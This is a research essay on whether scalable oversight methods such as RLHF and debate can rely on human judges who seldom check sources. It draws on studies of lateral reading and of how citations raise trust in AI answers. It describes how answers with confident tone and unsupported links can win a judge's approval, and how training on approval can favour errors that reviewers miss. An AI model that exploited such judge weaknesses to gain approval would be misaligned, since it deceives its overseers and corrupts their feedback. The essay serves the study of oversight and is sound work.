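# Can scalable oversight rely on human judges who ignore where claims come from?

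## What human feedback and debate ask of the judge

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not reliably judge unaided. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which companies that build chatbots show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the replies to train the chatbot. Debate, one of the best-known proposals for harder tasks, has two AI systems argue for opposing answers until a judge picks a winner. Both methods depend on a judge's verdict, and research on how people read online gives some reason to worry about that verdict, because readers often judge a text by its look and fluency and seldom check its source.

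Suppose someone taking an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a bad back. One answer, in three plain sentences, advises asking a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can make the blood-pressure drug less effective and, together with it, harm the kidneys. It adds that paracetamol is usually the safer choice. The other answer fills a page with headings, confident clinical vocabulary and seven links, and wrongly concludes that the two drugs act on separate systems and do not interact. The links lead to real pages about ibuprofen, but none of them supports that conclusion. The judge has no medical training and only five minutes. That is too little time to read seven pages, but enough to look up the combination on one good health site.

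### From a vote to a training signal

With human feedback, the judge is a rater paid to compare two answers to a question and pick one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, called a reward model. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number, and training makes the answers people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. The chatbot then produces new answers, most of which no person reads. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards whatever scores well.

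A comparison records little of the rater's reasoning. If a rater prefers a long answer to a short one, the record is the same whether the rater read all seven linked pages or merely liked the look of them. Mistakes that vary from rater to rater tend to average out over many comparisons, but systematic errors, which judges share and repeat, do not. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the general point that supervised learning can remove unsystematic errors from its training data but cannot otherwise go beyond that data. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) says that preferences can reflect length, persuasiveness and agreement with the rater's own views instead of correctness.

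Human biases will still matter if developers automate the rating, as they are keen to do, argued Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, in an October 2025 keynote. According to Edmund Lau's write-up, *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, researchers still spot-check the data and the outputs after automation, and they bring their biases to those checks. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) likewise find human judgement at every stage of the process, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system.

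### When seeing the answer is not enough

Irving and his co-authors sort tasks by what a person can still do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a system can learn those by imitation. They can't perform others, like a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well, and RLHF suits these. In a third group, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to detect even after reading the whole answer. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda defines the problem of scalable oversight as rewarding the right behaviour when people can't judge that behaviour efficiently. For a lay judge, the ibuprofen question is already in this third group, though any pharmacist could settle it. The researchers worry more about questions that no human expert could settle. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect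 human feedback to become a poor way to steer AI systems if those systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. They propose having a second, equally capable system point out the flaws in the first one's output.

Debate is the best-developed version of that idea. In the 2018 design, both systems see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making a limited number of short statements. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction like "whoever said the most useful true thing". Only one side can win, so training pushes each debater to find flaws in its opponent's case. On the ibuprofen question, a debater for the short answer might reply to the seven links just by pointing out that the page linked for "no interaction" never mentions ACE inhibitors.

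Debate is used during training, and afterwards the system can answer users directly, without a debate. Because having people judge every debate would take too much of their time, Irving and colleagues propose training a model on human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Debate therefore keeps much of RLHF's training setup but changes what the judge examines.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The consultant may know as much as a debater, but no opponent contradicts it, so if judges do better with debate, the opponent is the likely reason. To imitate a gap in ability between AI and judge, experimenters commonly create an information asymmetry by giving the debaters a text or a set of facts that the judge cannot see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates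 with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave only the debaters the full story on which the questions were based, and made the models argue for the right answer exactly half the time. The original debate proposal lets both debaters defend the same answer, so neither has to lie, but experimenters need some models to argue for wrong answers to test whether lying helps them win.

### Three things a judge might check

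The provenance of a claim, or where it comes from, can mean its evidence, its speaker or its derivation. A judge may know a lot about one of these and nothing about the others.

Evidence means the pages, data or testimony that an answer cites. The check for citation support is whether the cited page backs the claim. The speaker is whoever asserts the claim, including what they stand to gain from being believed. A chatbot run by a pharmacy chain might lean towards selling ibuprofen, while one trained with RLHF leans towards pleasing raters, whoever runs it. Derivation is how the system reached its answer. One system searches, reads and then concludes, while another writes its conclusion from memory and adds links afterwards, but the resulting pages can look exactly alike.

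| Scheme | Evidence | Speaker | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF comparison | Links, if the answer has any; the rater may or may not open them | Usually hidden | Mostly hidden, apart from any reasoning in the answer |
| Consultancy | Whatever the consultant chooses to show | Known to be arguing one side, perhaps the wrong one | Visible only as far as the judge's questions draw it out |
| Debate over a hidden text | Excerpts, which the experimenter can guarantee as genuine | Both known to be trying to win | An opponent can attack weak steps in the argument |
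| Debate on an open question | Links and quotations, which an opponent can contest | Both known to be trying to win | An opponent can attack weak steps in the argument |

Comparison platforms deliberately hide who wrote each answer. Chatbot Arena, the public site that made this kind of voting popular, showed visitors two anonymous answers and revealed the models' names only after the vote. This was sensible, because a famous name would sway people, but it also withheld information about the source that readers rely on elsewhere. How much this matters for an RLHF rater is debatable, since very often both answers come from versions of one model and the rater would learn little from a name.

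In debate and consultancy, the judge knows from the start that the speaker is trying to win and can discount its claims accordingly, which is more useful than knowing the speaker's name. How the speaker reached its answer is harder to see than its identity or its aim. The argument a debater builds for the judge may differ from the reasoning that led to its answer, and a good opponent tests the argument rather than that reasoning.

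### What each scheme takes for granted

RLHF relies on better answers tending to get more approval from human raters. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, deny that this holds for tasks they call hard-to-supervise and fuzzy, where no clear criteria exist and human judgement is systematically flawed. Training optimises for approval, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their subject is the automation of AI safety research, where experts themselves disagree. Experts agree on the ibuprofen question, but a layperson in a hurry can still get it badly wrong. Provenance could prevent that, because someone who cannot assess the pharmacology can still find out what a pharmacist would say. For factual answers, then, assuming that approval tracks quality also means assuming that raters look beyond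 the text of the answer.

It is hard to find anyone making sure that human judges ignore where claims come from. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and they tested that judgement with 416 raters, who gave 35,613 judgements across eight sets of tasks. The instructions for one set forbade outside help. The other instructions that they inspected did not say whether raters could search the web, and the team does not know who did. On the two sets that tested factual knowledge, the AI models used as a benchmark could search. Without AI assistance, panels of three raters got 62.5% of all items right, against 65.3% for Claude Sonnet, one of the benchmark models. It is unclear how much of either figure depends on looking things up. The team was studying whether people and models make different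 mistakes, and commercial rating guidelines may well be stricter. Still, if researchers who care about oversight do not settle whether raters can search, it would be rash to assume that everyone else does.

Debate replaces RLHF's premise with the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", in the words of the 2018 debate paper. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described this as the assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying. They asked whether it holds outside domains where statements are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

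Neither version mentions sources. They come up indirectly, in a passage about questions that involve more material than a judge could ever read, such as the whole internet. For these questions, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of the material, such as part of a web page, but they add that debate works only if the revealed piece cannot be a lie. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge never sees it, they can argue about it forever and the judge will learn nothing. In their picture game, the debaters describe a photograph that the judge cannot see. Each debater may reveal one pixel, and the software guarantees that the pixel is genuine. The threat of revealing it keeps the debaters' other claims fairly honest.

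A hyperlink comes with no such guarantee. The page may not exist, it may not contain the claim, or it may contain the claim and be wrong. Debate has an advantage over RLHF here, because the opponent gains by pointing out these problems. But if one debater says the page rules out an interaction and the other says it never mentions ACE inhibitors, the judge must either open the page or go by who sounds surer. As Liu and colleagues put it, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

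Experimenters tend to close this gap themselves. Liu's team drew its debates from detective stories and told the AI debaters to keep to the facts of the story, without bringing in outside evidence or inventing any. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of rhetoric, but results from such set-ups bear on how people weigh arguments about evidence that somebody has already vouched for, and much less on what people do when the evidence itself might be bogus.

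### The call to test judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, came closer than anyone to stating the assumption outright. One of their requirements for a worthwhile debate experiment is that the judge can check some facts, either by recognising them as true once a debater presents them or by looking them up. They imagine a judge who can check facts but does not know where to look. An honest debater could point this judge in the right direction, so debate corrects errors. They also imagine a judge with a strong confirmation bias, who happily accepts misleading sources and will not listen to explanations of why they mislead. Debate then amplifies errors, and a debater's best strategy may be thoroughly malicious. They guessed, from intuition alone, that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, and they did not know on which side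 of the threshold people fall.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed testing debate by experiment. AI systems at the time could not hold a serious debate in natural language, so people would play the debaters as well as the judge, and social scientists would design the studies. The experiments would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Debaters should not be picked at random, because practised liars might succeed where beginners fail.

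They had already tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science, with experts arguing before a layperson who acted as judge. The debaters could point to a snippet of a definition on Wikipedia but not to any page that answered the question directly. In one debate the judge picked the liar. The evidence was sound, but the judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert couldn't tell what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. For the next debate they let a judge ask questions throughout. This is only one anecdote, but it is a reason not to expect too much from source-checking alone.

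The 2019 article focuses on seven questions about judges: how good people are at judging by default, whether it is possible to distinguish good judges from bad ones, whether the skill carries over between subjects, whether training improves it, which kinds of questions people answer well, which restrictions make a debate easier to judge, and whether teams do better than individuals.

UK AISI resumed the programme in 2025. Buhl and her co-authors had sketched a debate safety case, a structured argument for why a system trained by debate would be safe, and the institute's summary of it lists "good human input" among the requirements for debate. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving model the person as an oracle that takes in a question and returns an answer with some randomness. They ask how a debate procedure could stay safe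 when the oracle is systematically wrong. This abstraction suits the mathematics, but it does not represent how the judge arrives at an answer, including any checking of sources.

UK AISI's agenda on cognitive science, which builds on Irving and Askell, partly examines how human judges work. It lists eight sub-problems about systematic human error. These include whether it would help to give raters more time, weight their votes by confidence, pool their votes, let them talk to each other first, or let them question the model. Another is whether AI offers signals like the tone, confidence or crispness of a message, which let non-experts judge a human expert's trustworthiness. Relying on such signals may be risky. Tone is a surface cue, a feature that makes a text seem credible without bearing on its truth, and training on raters' votes can change an AI system's tone far more easily than a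 human expert can change theirs.

In 2026 Voudouris and colleagues, including Irving, still described the cognitive and social side of these judgements as "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by the judge's expertise. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same people, asks what human feedback signals measure. They are arguing for a research programme, so they may overstate the gap, and experiments with human judges of debates did take place in the intervening years. But their complaint looks fair on provenance. Limited attention and limited expertise both affect how judges handle it, yet none of UK AISI's eight sub-problems, and none of the seven questions from 2019, is about whether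 a judge opens the link or finds out who is speaking. The best evidence on that comes from research outside AI on how people decide whether to believe a web page.

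## How people judge whether a text can be believed

People usually decide whether to believe an unfamiliar web page without leaving it. They notice the name and address early, and the word "College" or an address ending in .org may already half convince them. They then notice the layout, the absence of adverts, and signs of scholarship such as an abstract or a list of references. They skim the text and consider whether it sounds right. More careful readers click on the "About" page, which the site's owners wrote themselves, but very few readers go on to find out who those owners are.

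### Forty-five people with a browser

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people evaluate live websites. Ten were historians with doctorates, who seemed likely to do well because their training consists largely of asking who wrote a document and why. Ten were professional fact checkers, and 25 were first-year undergraduates at Stanford University. Participants thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. They could click on anything, open new tabs and search, and the researchers reminded them at the start of each task to do whatever they normally would.

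One task was to compare two articles about bullying in schools. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and is the largest professional body of its kind in the world. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools against recognising any group of pupils as particularly at risk, although studies have found that most gay pupils suffer harassment. The College has an official-looking logo and a bland "About" page, but anyone who looks for its social views can find them.

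All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Fifteen of the 25 students chose the College, and five chose the Academy. Two of the historians worked much like the fact checkers, and five of the others would not choose between the Academy and the College.

The fact checkers left the College's page after about half a minute on average. One of them, Checker C, left after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read its Wikipedia entry. When he returned to the article, he recognised a phrase about not singling out any group as likely code for gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, which means checking a source by leaving it to see what others say about it. Leaving is not enough by itself, because eight historians and 16 students also left the page, but most of them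 never looked into the organisation. The students tended to follow links that happened to interest them.

The historians' response to the College's references is directly relevant to AI answers with links. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references, and although they question sources for a living, they generally took the presence of citations as a reason for trust. One said, "They're citing real journals so I trust them a little bit more." Most of the College's ten references were to journals, but the list also included an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group.

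A second task used an article that blamed high minimum wages for expensive food and lost jobs. The website named a "nonprofit research organization" as its sponsor. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, was behind both, but neither disclosed this. After five minutes, four-fifths of the students had spent no time looking into who was behind the site. Some historians tried to investigate but lacked the technique. One searched for the site's name without quotation marks and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to check.

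The last task that Wineburg and McGrew describe in detail had a different result. Participants read a news story about nine pupils who had sued California over teacher tenure, and had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal bill of more than a million dollars. With a definite question to answer, the students searched at once and were the fastest to find the name. But many took it from the first site they reached. One got it from a campaign site that a teachers' union had set up to oppose the lawsuit, and did not comment on the site's slant. The fact checkers read through the search results before clicking any, and usually confirmed the name elsewhere.

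| | Fact checkers (10) | Historians (10) | Students (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the College's page | All, after 32 seconds on average | 8, after 88 seconds | 16, after 100 seconds |
| Verdict on the two medical bodies | All preferred the Academy | Often undecided | 15 preferred the College, 5 the Academy |
| Traced the minimum-wage site to the PR firm | 10, in 3 min 25 s on average | 6, in 6 min | 10, in 6 min 59 s |
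| Average time to find who paid for the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Quality of that answer, from 0 to 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Forty-five is a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and people probably behave differently when they are being watched. The result also depends on the choice of websites. Leaving the page helps most when a site conceals something about its backers, so the fact checkers' advantage may be smaller on pages whose writers are honestly mistaken. The students did consider the source, and trusted the College because it sounded like a medical authority, but they made the mistake of accepting its own account of itself.

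### Teaching people to leave the page

People can learn lateral reading without years of newsroom experience. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in an article also titled *Lateral reading*, added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course at an American state university. Students watched videos explaining the method, tried it on websites about food, and then watched a recording of a researcher checking the same sites. Before and after the course, 87 students judged whether a website that rejects the scientific consensus on climate change was trustworthy. A quick search reveals the site's links to fossil fuel money.

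Before the modules, only three of the 87 students consulted another site, even though the instructions had told them they could open a new tab and search. In their written explanations, 23 students cited the .org address as a reason to trust the site, and 21 cited the mere presence of links. After the modules, 67 consulted another site, and only seven still saw links as a sign of trustworthiness.

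Yet only 36 of those 67 rightly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 looked elsewhere but then trusted it anyway or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. The same thing happened in *Measuring what matters*, a study of written answers from ninth graders (aged about 14 or 15). Attempts at lateral reading appeared in eight of 109 answers before five lessons and in 67 afterwards. Some of these pupils found out that companies like Exxon Mobil funded a climate website and counted the funding in its favour.

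Unlike those two studies, *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) included an untaught comparison group. Four instructors at a large public university taught lateral reading to 136 students in some sections of a civics course and gave the usual lessons to 94 students in other sections. The new material took six class sessions and three homework assignments. In the tests, students said how much they trusted each of four items, such as a photograph of deformed flowers or a clinic's article recommending baking soda for cancer, and explained why. Students earned the full four points for an explanation only if they had searched elsewhere and reached the right verdict.

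Both groups began with an average of about 1.2 points, little more than the score for merely reacting to the item itself. At the end, the taught students averaged 2.2, while the control group stayed at about 1.2. The teaching had a clear effect, but even after weeks on the subject, the taught students earned full marks on only about one item in four on average, and 39% earned them on none.

Brodsky and colleagues also asked students how often they checked sources when doing schoolwork. Before any teaching, the typical answer was between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7% of students earned full marks on even one item. Students answered 74% of the media literacy questions correctly at the outset, but a high score on them did not predict who would later check an item and judge it correctly.

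Some of the gains carry over to new subjects. Breakstone's students practised on nutrition and then took a test on social and political topics. Whether the gains last is unknown. Brodsky's team gave the final test about two weeks after the last practice session, and both teams acknowledge that they did not follow the students for longer or observe them outside the course. The students also knew that the test was about evaluating sources, which strongly hinted that they should do what the lessons had taught.

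Pimentel (2025), in *Learning to evaluate sources of science (mis)information on the internet*, studied what readers do after they leave the page. In this exploratory study, 43 ninth graders did eleven activities that combined online checking with three criteria: conflicts of interest, relevant scientific expertise, and agreement with the scientific consensus. Their scores improved significantly on all three, and more of them used outside sources, though they still had trouble combining the criteria with the searching. A pupil who has learned to ask about conflicts of interest should be less likely to treat oil money as a reason to trust a source. In *Science Education for the Internet Age*, a short summary for teachers, Pimentel stresses that professional-looking design is easy to fake. On the ibuprofen question, the consensus criterion would help the most.

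### When the text comes from a chatbot

Lateral reading relies on the reader being able to look up who owns a page. A chatbot's answer has no author in that sense, and knowing which company runs the chatbot does little to help a reader judge whether ibuprofen interacts with a blood-pressure drug. The reader can still check the claim or the pages the chatbot cites, but this is less convenient than looking up an owner.

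Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, observed 30 adults aged 18 to 39 as they researched questions online. The participants shared their screens over a video call and advised an imaginary friend who was considering an expensive juice detox. They used both Google and Bing-Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, in varying order, then did the same for a topic of their choice, such as Ritalin for children or radiation from wireless routers. The researchers interviewed them afterwards. The team collected its data in the summer of 2023, when most participants had barely used a chatbot, so their habits may have changed since.

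When they searched with Google, the participants did rather better than the Stanford students. All 30 consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones, such as a health ministry or an academic article, even when these were not at the top of the results. In the interviews, 26 people said that an author's expertise matters, but the researchers saw only four pay attention to who had written a page and only one search for more about the author.

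With Bing-Chat, half of the participants clicked on the links under an answer to check whether the pages matched what the chatbot had written. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues call this "representation evaluation". This check of citation support is useful because it would expose the seven links in the bad ibuprofen answer, but it does not show whether the pages the chatbot chose are good sources. Twelve people judged the chatbot by the names of the sites it cited. Nobody asked it why it had picked those sources or what expertise was behind them, although the researchers had shown everyone beforehand how to ask such questions. Nobody looked for the scientific consensus with either tool.

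A dozen participants trusted Bing-Chat because they assumed that machines are more objective than people. "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave," said one. Other participants might well have clicked on fewer sources at home than they did in the study. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues mention a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on fewer search results when an AI summary appeared above the results.

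Readers appear to judge text in much the same way whether they believe an AI or a person wrote it. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, labelled news articles and social media posts as the work of either an AI or a person. Participants found the texts about equally credible under either label, though they rated social media posts slightly higher when these were labelled as human. They used similar cues, and a similar number of them, under both labels, and their general attitude to AI made no difference. Other experiments on AI labels and on citations have had more varied results, but this one suggests that research on how people judge websites is a fair starting point for understanding how they judge AI answers.

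### Quick judgements and prior beliefs

Psychologists commonly explain this behaviour with a dual-process theory, in which people either judge a message quickly, from rules of thumb and general impressions, or work through it with effort. Brodsky and colleagues draw on a version by Miriam Metzger, co-author of *Equally Credible?*, in which readers make more effort when accuracy matters to them and they know how to check. A rater who will never meet the patient has less reason to make that effort than someone who is about to take the ibuprofen.

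In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10p, and they have to reject that quick answer to reach the correct one, 5p. Raters judge answers instead of producing them. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* (2026) adapts the idea to that job by asking people to evaluate answers supplied under ChatGPT's name. The paper also points out that people who accept the tempting wrong answer have not necessarily thought quickly. Some of the historians thought hard and were still wrong after ten minutes with the two medical bodies' websites.

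Wineburg and McGrew attribute the historians' mistake to the representativeness heuristic, a term the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used for the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. The College's website looked like a medical website, so people took it for one. The long answer about ibuprofen likewise resembles a careful medical answer. But Wineburg and McGrew accept some shortcuts, including lateral reading. The fact checkers ignored most of the text in front of them and relied on what other people had written about the source, which its owners could not easily control. On this view, urging raters to read an answer more slowly could waste their time.

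Readers' existing opinions also affect how they judge an argument, even when it needs no outside checking. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann first measured what people believed about eight disputed claims, then showed them good and bad arguments of the kind found on social media. They report in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2026) that people's ratings depended more on what they already believed than on how good the argument was. Similarly, *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration as stronger when they agreed with them.

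Participants in this line of research also took the quality of arguments into account. FORRT, an open-science organisation that catalogues replications, lists a follow-up by Deans-Browne and colleagues (2024) that confirmed the effect of belief. It also found that people rated good arguments highest, inconsistent ones lower, and mere appeals to authority lowest. This counts against the view that an expert's name is enough to win over a lay audience.

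People's prior beliefs can also influence how they search for evidence. In the study by Dabran-Zivan and colleagues, 16 of the 30 participants searched for or interpreted information in a way that favoured what they already thought, and these 16 did so with both Google and Bing-Chat. One was convinced that people should use only reusable cutlery, so he searched for the disadvantages of bamboo utensils and then asked Bing-Chat about them. Another read an official recommendation of Ritalin for young children, dismissed it, and asked the chatbot about side effects. Both left the page to look for more information, so a judge with a web browser may likewise come back with better support for the wrong verdict.

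### The case that people are hard to fool

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues argued that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They reasoned from evolution that if listeners believed everything they heard, speakers could exploit them, listening would stop being worthwhile, and communication would collapse. Since it has not collapsed, listeners must filter what they hear, by considering whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning and whether the message fits with what they already know. Mercier went further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and that people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

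On this view, it is partly reasonable for readers to let prior beliefs influence how they judge an argument. If a stranger produces a neat argument that paracetamol cures baldness, it is sensible to suspect the argument. A reader who judged arguments only on their internal quality could be misled by anyone clever enough to build a good one. This defence works best where the prior belief is well founded. It is much weaker for opinions about immigration, where people start from opposite views and cannot all be right.

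Experiments with news headlines give the optimists some support. *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,217 Americans saw real headlines in the format of Facebook posts. Some headlines had a banner with the publisher's logo, and others had every trace of the publisher removed. Neither change significantly affected whether people thought a headline accurate or wanted to share it. After further surveys, which brought the total to nearly 7,000 people, Dias and colleagues concluded that making publishers more visible does not help and might even do harm. Their explanation is that unreliable publishers tend to produce implausible headlines, so readers who notice the implausibility already have most of the information the publisher's name could give them.

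So a reader who ignores the source is not necessarily careless, since the name may be redundant. People also don't ignore sources altogether. *The context of content* describes an experiment in which 1,979 people found arguments in news articles more credible when the articles cited experts instead of random citizens. The type of online outlet made no difference. This need not contradict the low marks for appeals to authority in Deans-Browne's follow-up, because citing an expert may make an argument with some substance more credible and still be a poor substitute for an argument.

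Plausibility helps only readers who know enough to find something implausible. Most adults have a sense of what politicians do and don't do, so a wild headline about one seems odd to them. Few have a similar sense of how painkillers affect the kidneys, so "these two drugs act on separate systems" sounds reasonable to a layperson whether or not it is true. Plausibility therefore protects judges least on the kind of question scalable oversight is meant for.

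Readers and raters also differ in what they can do when they doubt a text. A reader who doubts a web page can ignore it and carry on as before, and much of the resistance that Mercier describes takes this form. A rater has to choose between two answers, and on many questions has no prior belief to fall back on. Vigilance that would protect the rater as a reader may therefore lead to little more than a guess.

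### From volunteers to paid raters

Nobody in these studies was doing a rater's job, but the fact checkers come closest. They were paid professionals who worked to deadlines and, as Wineburg and McGrew point out, could lose their jobs over mistakes. Their results show that five minutes is often enough for a check. They took under three and a half minutes on average to find the PR firm behind the minimum-wage site, and finding out whether ibuprofen interacts with an ACE inhibitor is easier. But they were a small, experienced group with strong reasons to be careful, whereas a rater paid per comparison would have a reason to hurry.

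The effect of instructions seems to depend heavily on what they ask for. Permission to search led three of Breakstone's 87 students to do so. Wineburg and McGrew's students started searching within seconds when asked a specific question, who paid for the lawsuit, but 15 of the 25 still found no answer or relied on questionable sources. After weeks of teaching, Brodsky's students checked and judged correctly about a quarter of the time. If raters respond similarly, a guideline to "find out whether a health authority confirms this" should work much better than one that allows outside research, though raters would still need some training in choosing sources. This is an extrapolation from students, and experiments with judges who do their own research online test it more directly.

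Paying judges does not remove the differences between them. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) collected more than 4,000 credibility ratings of 50 climate science articles from journalism students and freelancers hired through Upwork, and compared these raters with journalists and scientists. The differences between the crowds' ratings and the experts' depended on the raters' demographics and political leanings, the article's genre, and the publication's partisanship. A developer who recruits many raters with similar views could therefore collect systematic errors.

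Most of this research also tests a slightly different skill from the one oversight needs. Students passed when they recognised that a website was untrustworthy, but raters of AI answers mostly have to judge particular claims, and even an untrustworthy website can be right about a fact that a respected one gets wrong. Raters often judge dozens of claims in a day, which might make checking automatic or wear the habit away, and a one-hour session with a volunteer cannot show which. Asking raters how often they check would not settle it either, given how far Brodsky's students overestimated themselves. Researchers would have to record raters' screens, as Wineburg and McGrew did with their historians, during the raters' ordinary work.

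## How citations and source labels change trust in AI answers

In the ibuprofen example, the wrong answer has seven links and the right one has none. If people trust answers with links more, whether or not the links support them, the wrong answer starts with an advantage, and a developer who sees only the votes will not know why it won. Two randomised experiments from the spring of 2024 measured how much trust links add to an AI answer and whether people mind when the links are bad.

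### Two experiments with bad links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 American adults whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched those of the US population. Each participant read answers to nine search queries, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI search, and their wording was the same for everyone. One group saw the bare text and knew that AI had written it. Another group saw the text with clickable references. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five ratings into a trust score.

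References slightly raised both the trust score (by 0.09 points) and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend (by 0.12). In some of the answers shown to the references group, the researchers had replaced one good link with a bad one. Across these answers, five of the bad links were broken and two led to an irrelevant page. The swap lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and had no measurable effect on how long people spent on an answer or how often they clicked.

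Li and Aral had to leave two of the nine answers out of this comparison because Google's own references were already faulty. The vaccine answer, for instance, recommended a booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the page it cited gave a much wider age range. An ordinary search can therefore show people a medical claim that its citation doesn't support.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask ten questions on any topic. A website passed the questions to ChatGPT, cut the answers to three sentences and added zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. Some participants got relevant addresses from a Google search, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust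 in each answer from 1 to 10.

Answers without citations averaged 7.73, answers with one citation 8.10 and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five was not significant, so the seven links in the bad ibuprofen answer may increase trust little more than a single link would.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. After adjusting for demographics, they found that valid citations added 0.39 points and that random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. These figures imply that random citations added only about 0.13 points over having no citations. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.09, so the gain could easily be chance. The only direct comparison they report between random citations and none is limited to random-citation answers whose citations a participant had checked. Those answers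 averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant.

Participants checked a citation on just under 10% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. These figures overstate the amount of checking, because moving the mouse over the number to see the address counted as a check, even if the person never opened the page. In the experiment by Li and Aral, people with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people without them and made roughly one extra click for every three answers, so most of those links probably went unopened too.

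### Did anyone notice the bad links?

The two experiments' results seem to conflict on whether link validity matters, and differences in design may partly explain why. Li and Aral broke one link per answer and left the others intact, whereas Ding and colleagues replaced every link with a random web address. A random address can look wrong at a glance, but a broken link looks normal until somebody clicks on it. People who chose their own questions may also have cared more about the answers than people who were assigned a question about tax revenue.

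All of this assumes that participants noticed the random addresses, which is doubtful. Valid and random citations looked identical until a participant moved the mouse over them, which happened on about one answer in ten. For those answers alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, each would have had to lose nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Participants who had seen a random address also didn't rate later answers lower.

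Most of the gap between valid and random citations therefore probably has another cause, such as chance differences between the 110 people who got valid citations and the 87 who got random ones. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. If the gap does have another cause, the two experiments hardly disagree, because most people in both did not check the links and so could not react to a bad one.

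Participants who trusted an answer less were more likely to check its citations. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. But people could also have lost trust because of what they saw when they checked. If doubt comes first, people will be least likely to check fluent, confident answers like the page-long one about ibuprofen. More citations may partly offset this, since 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw only one.

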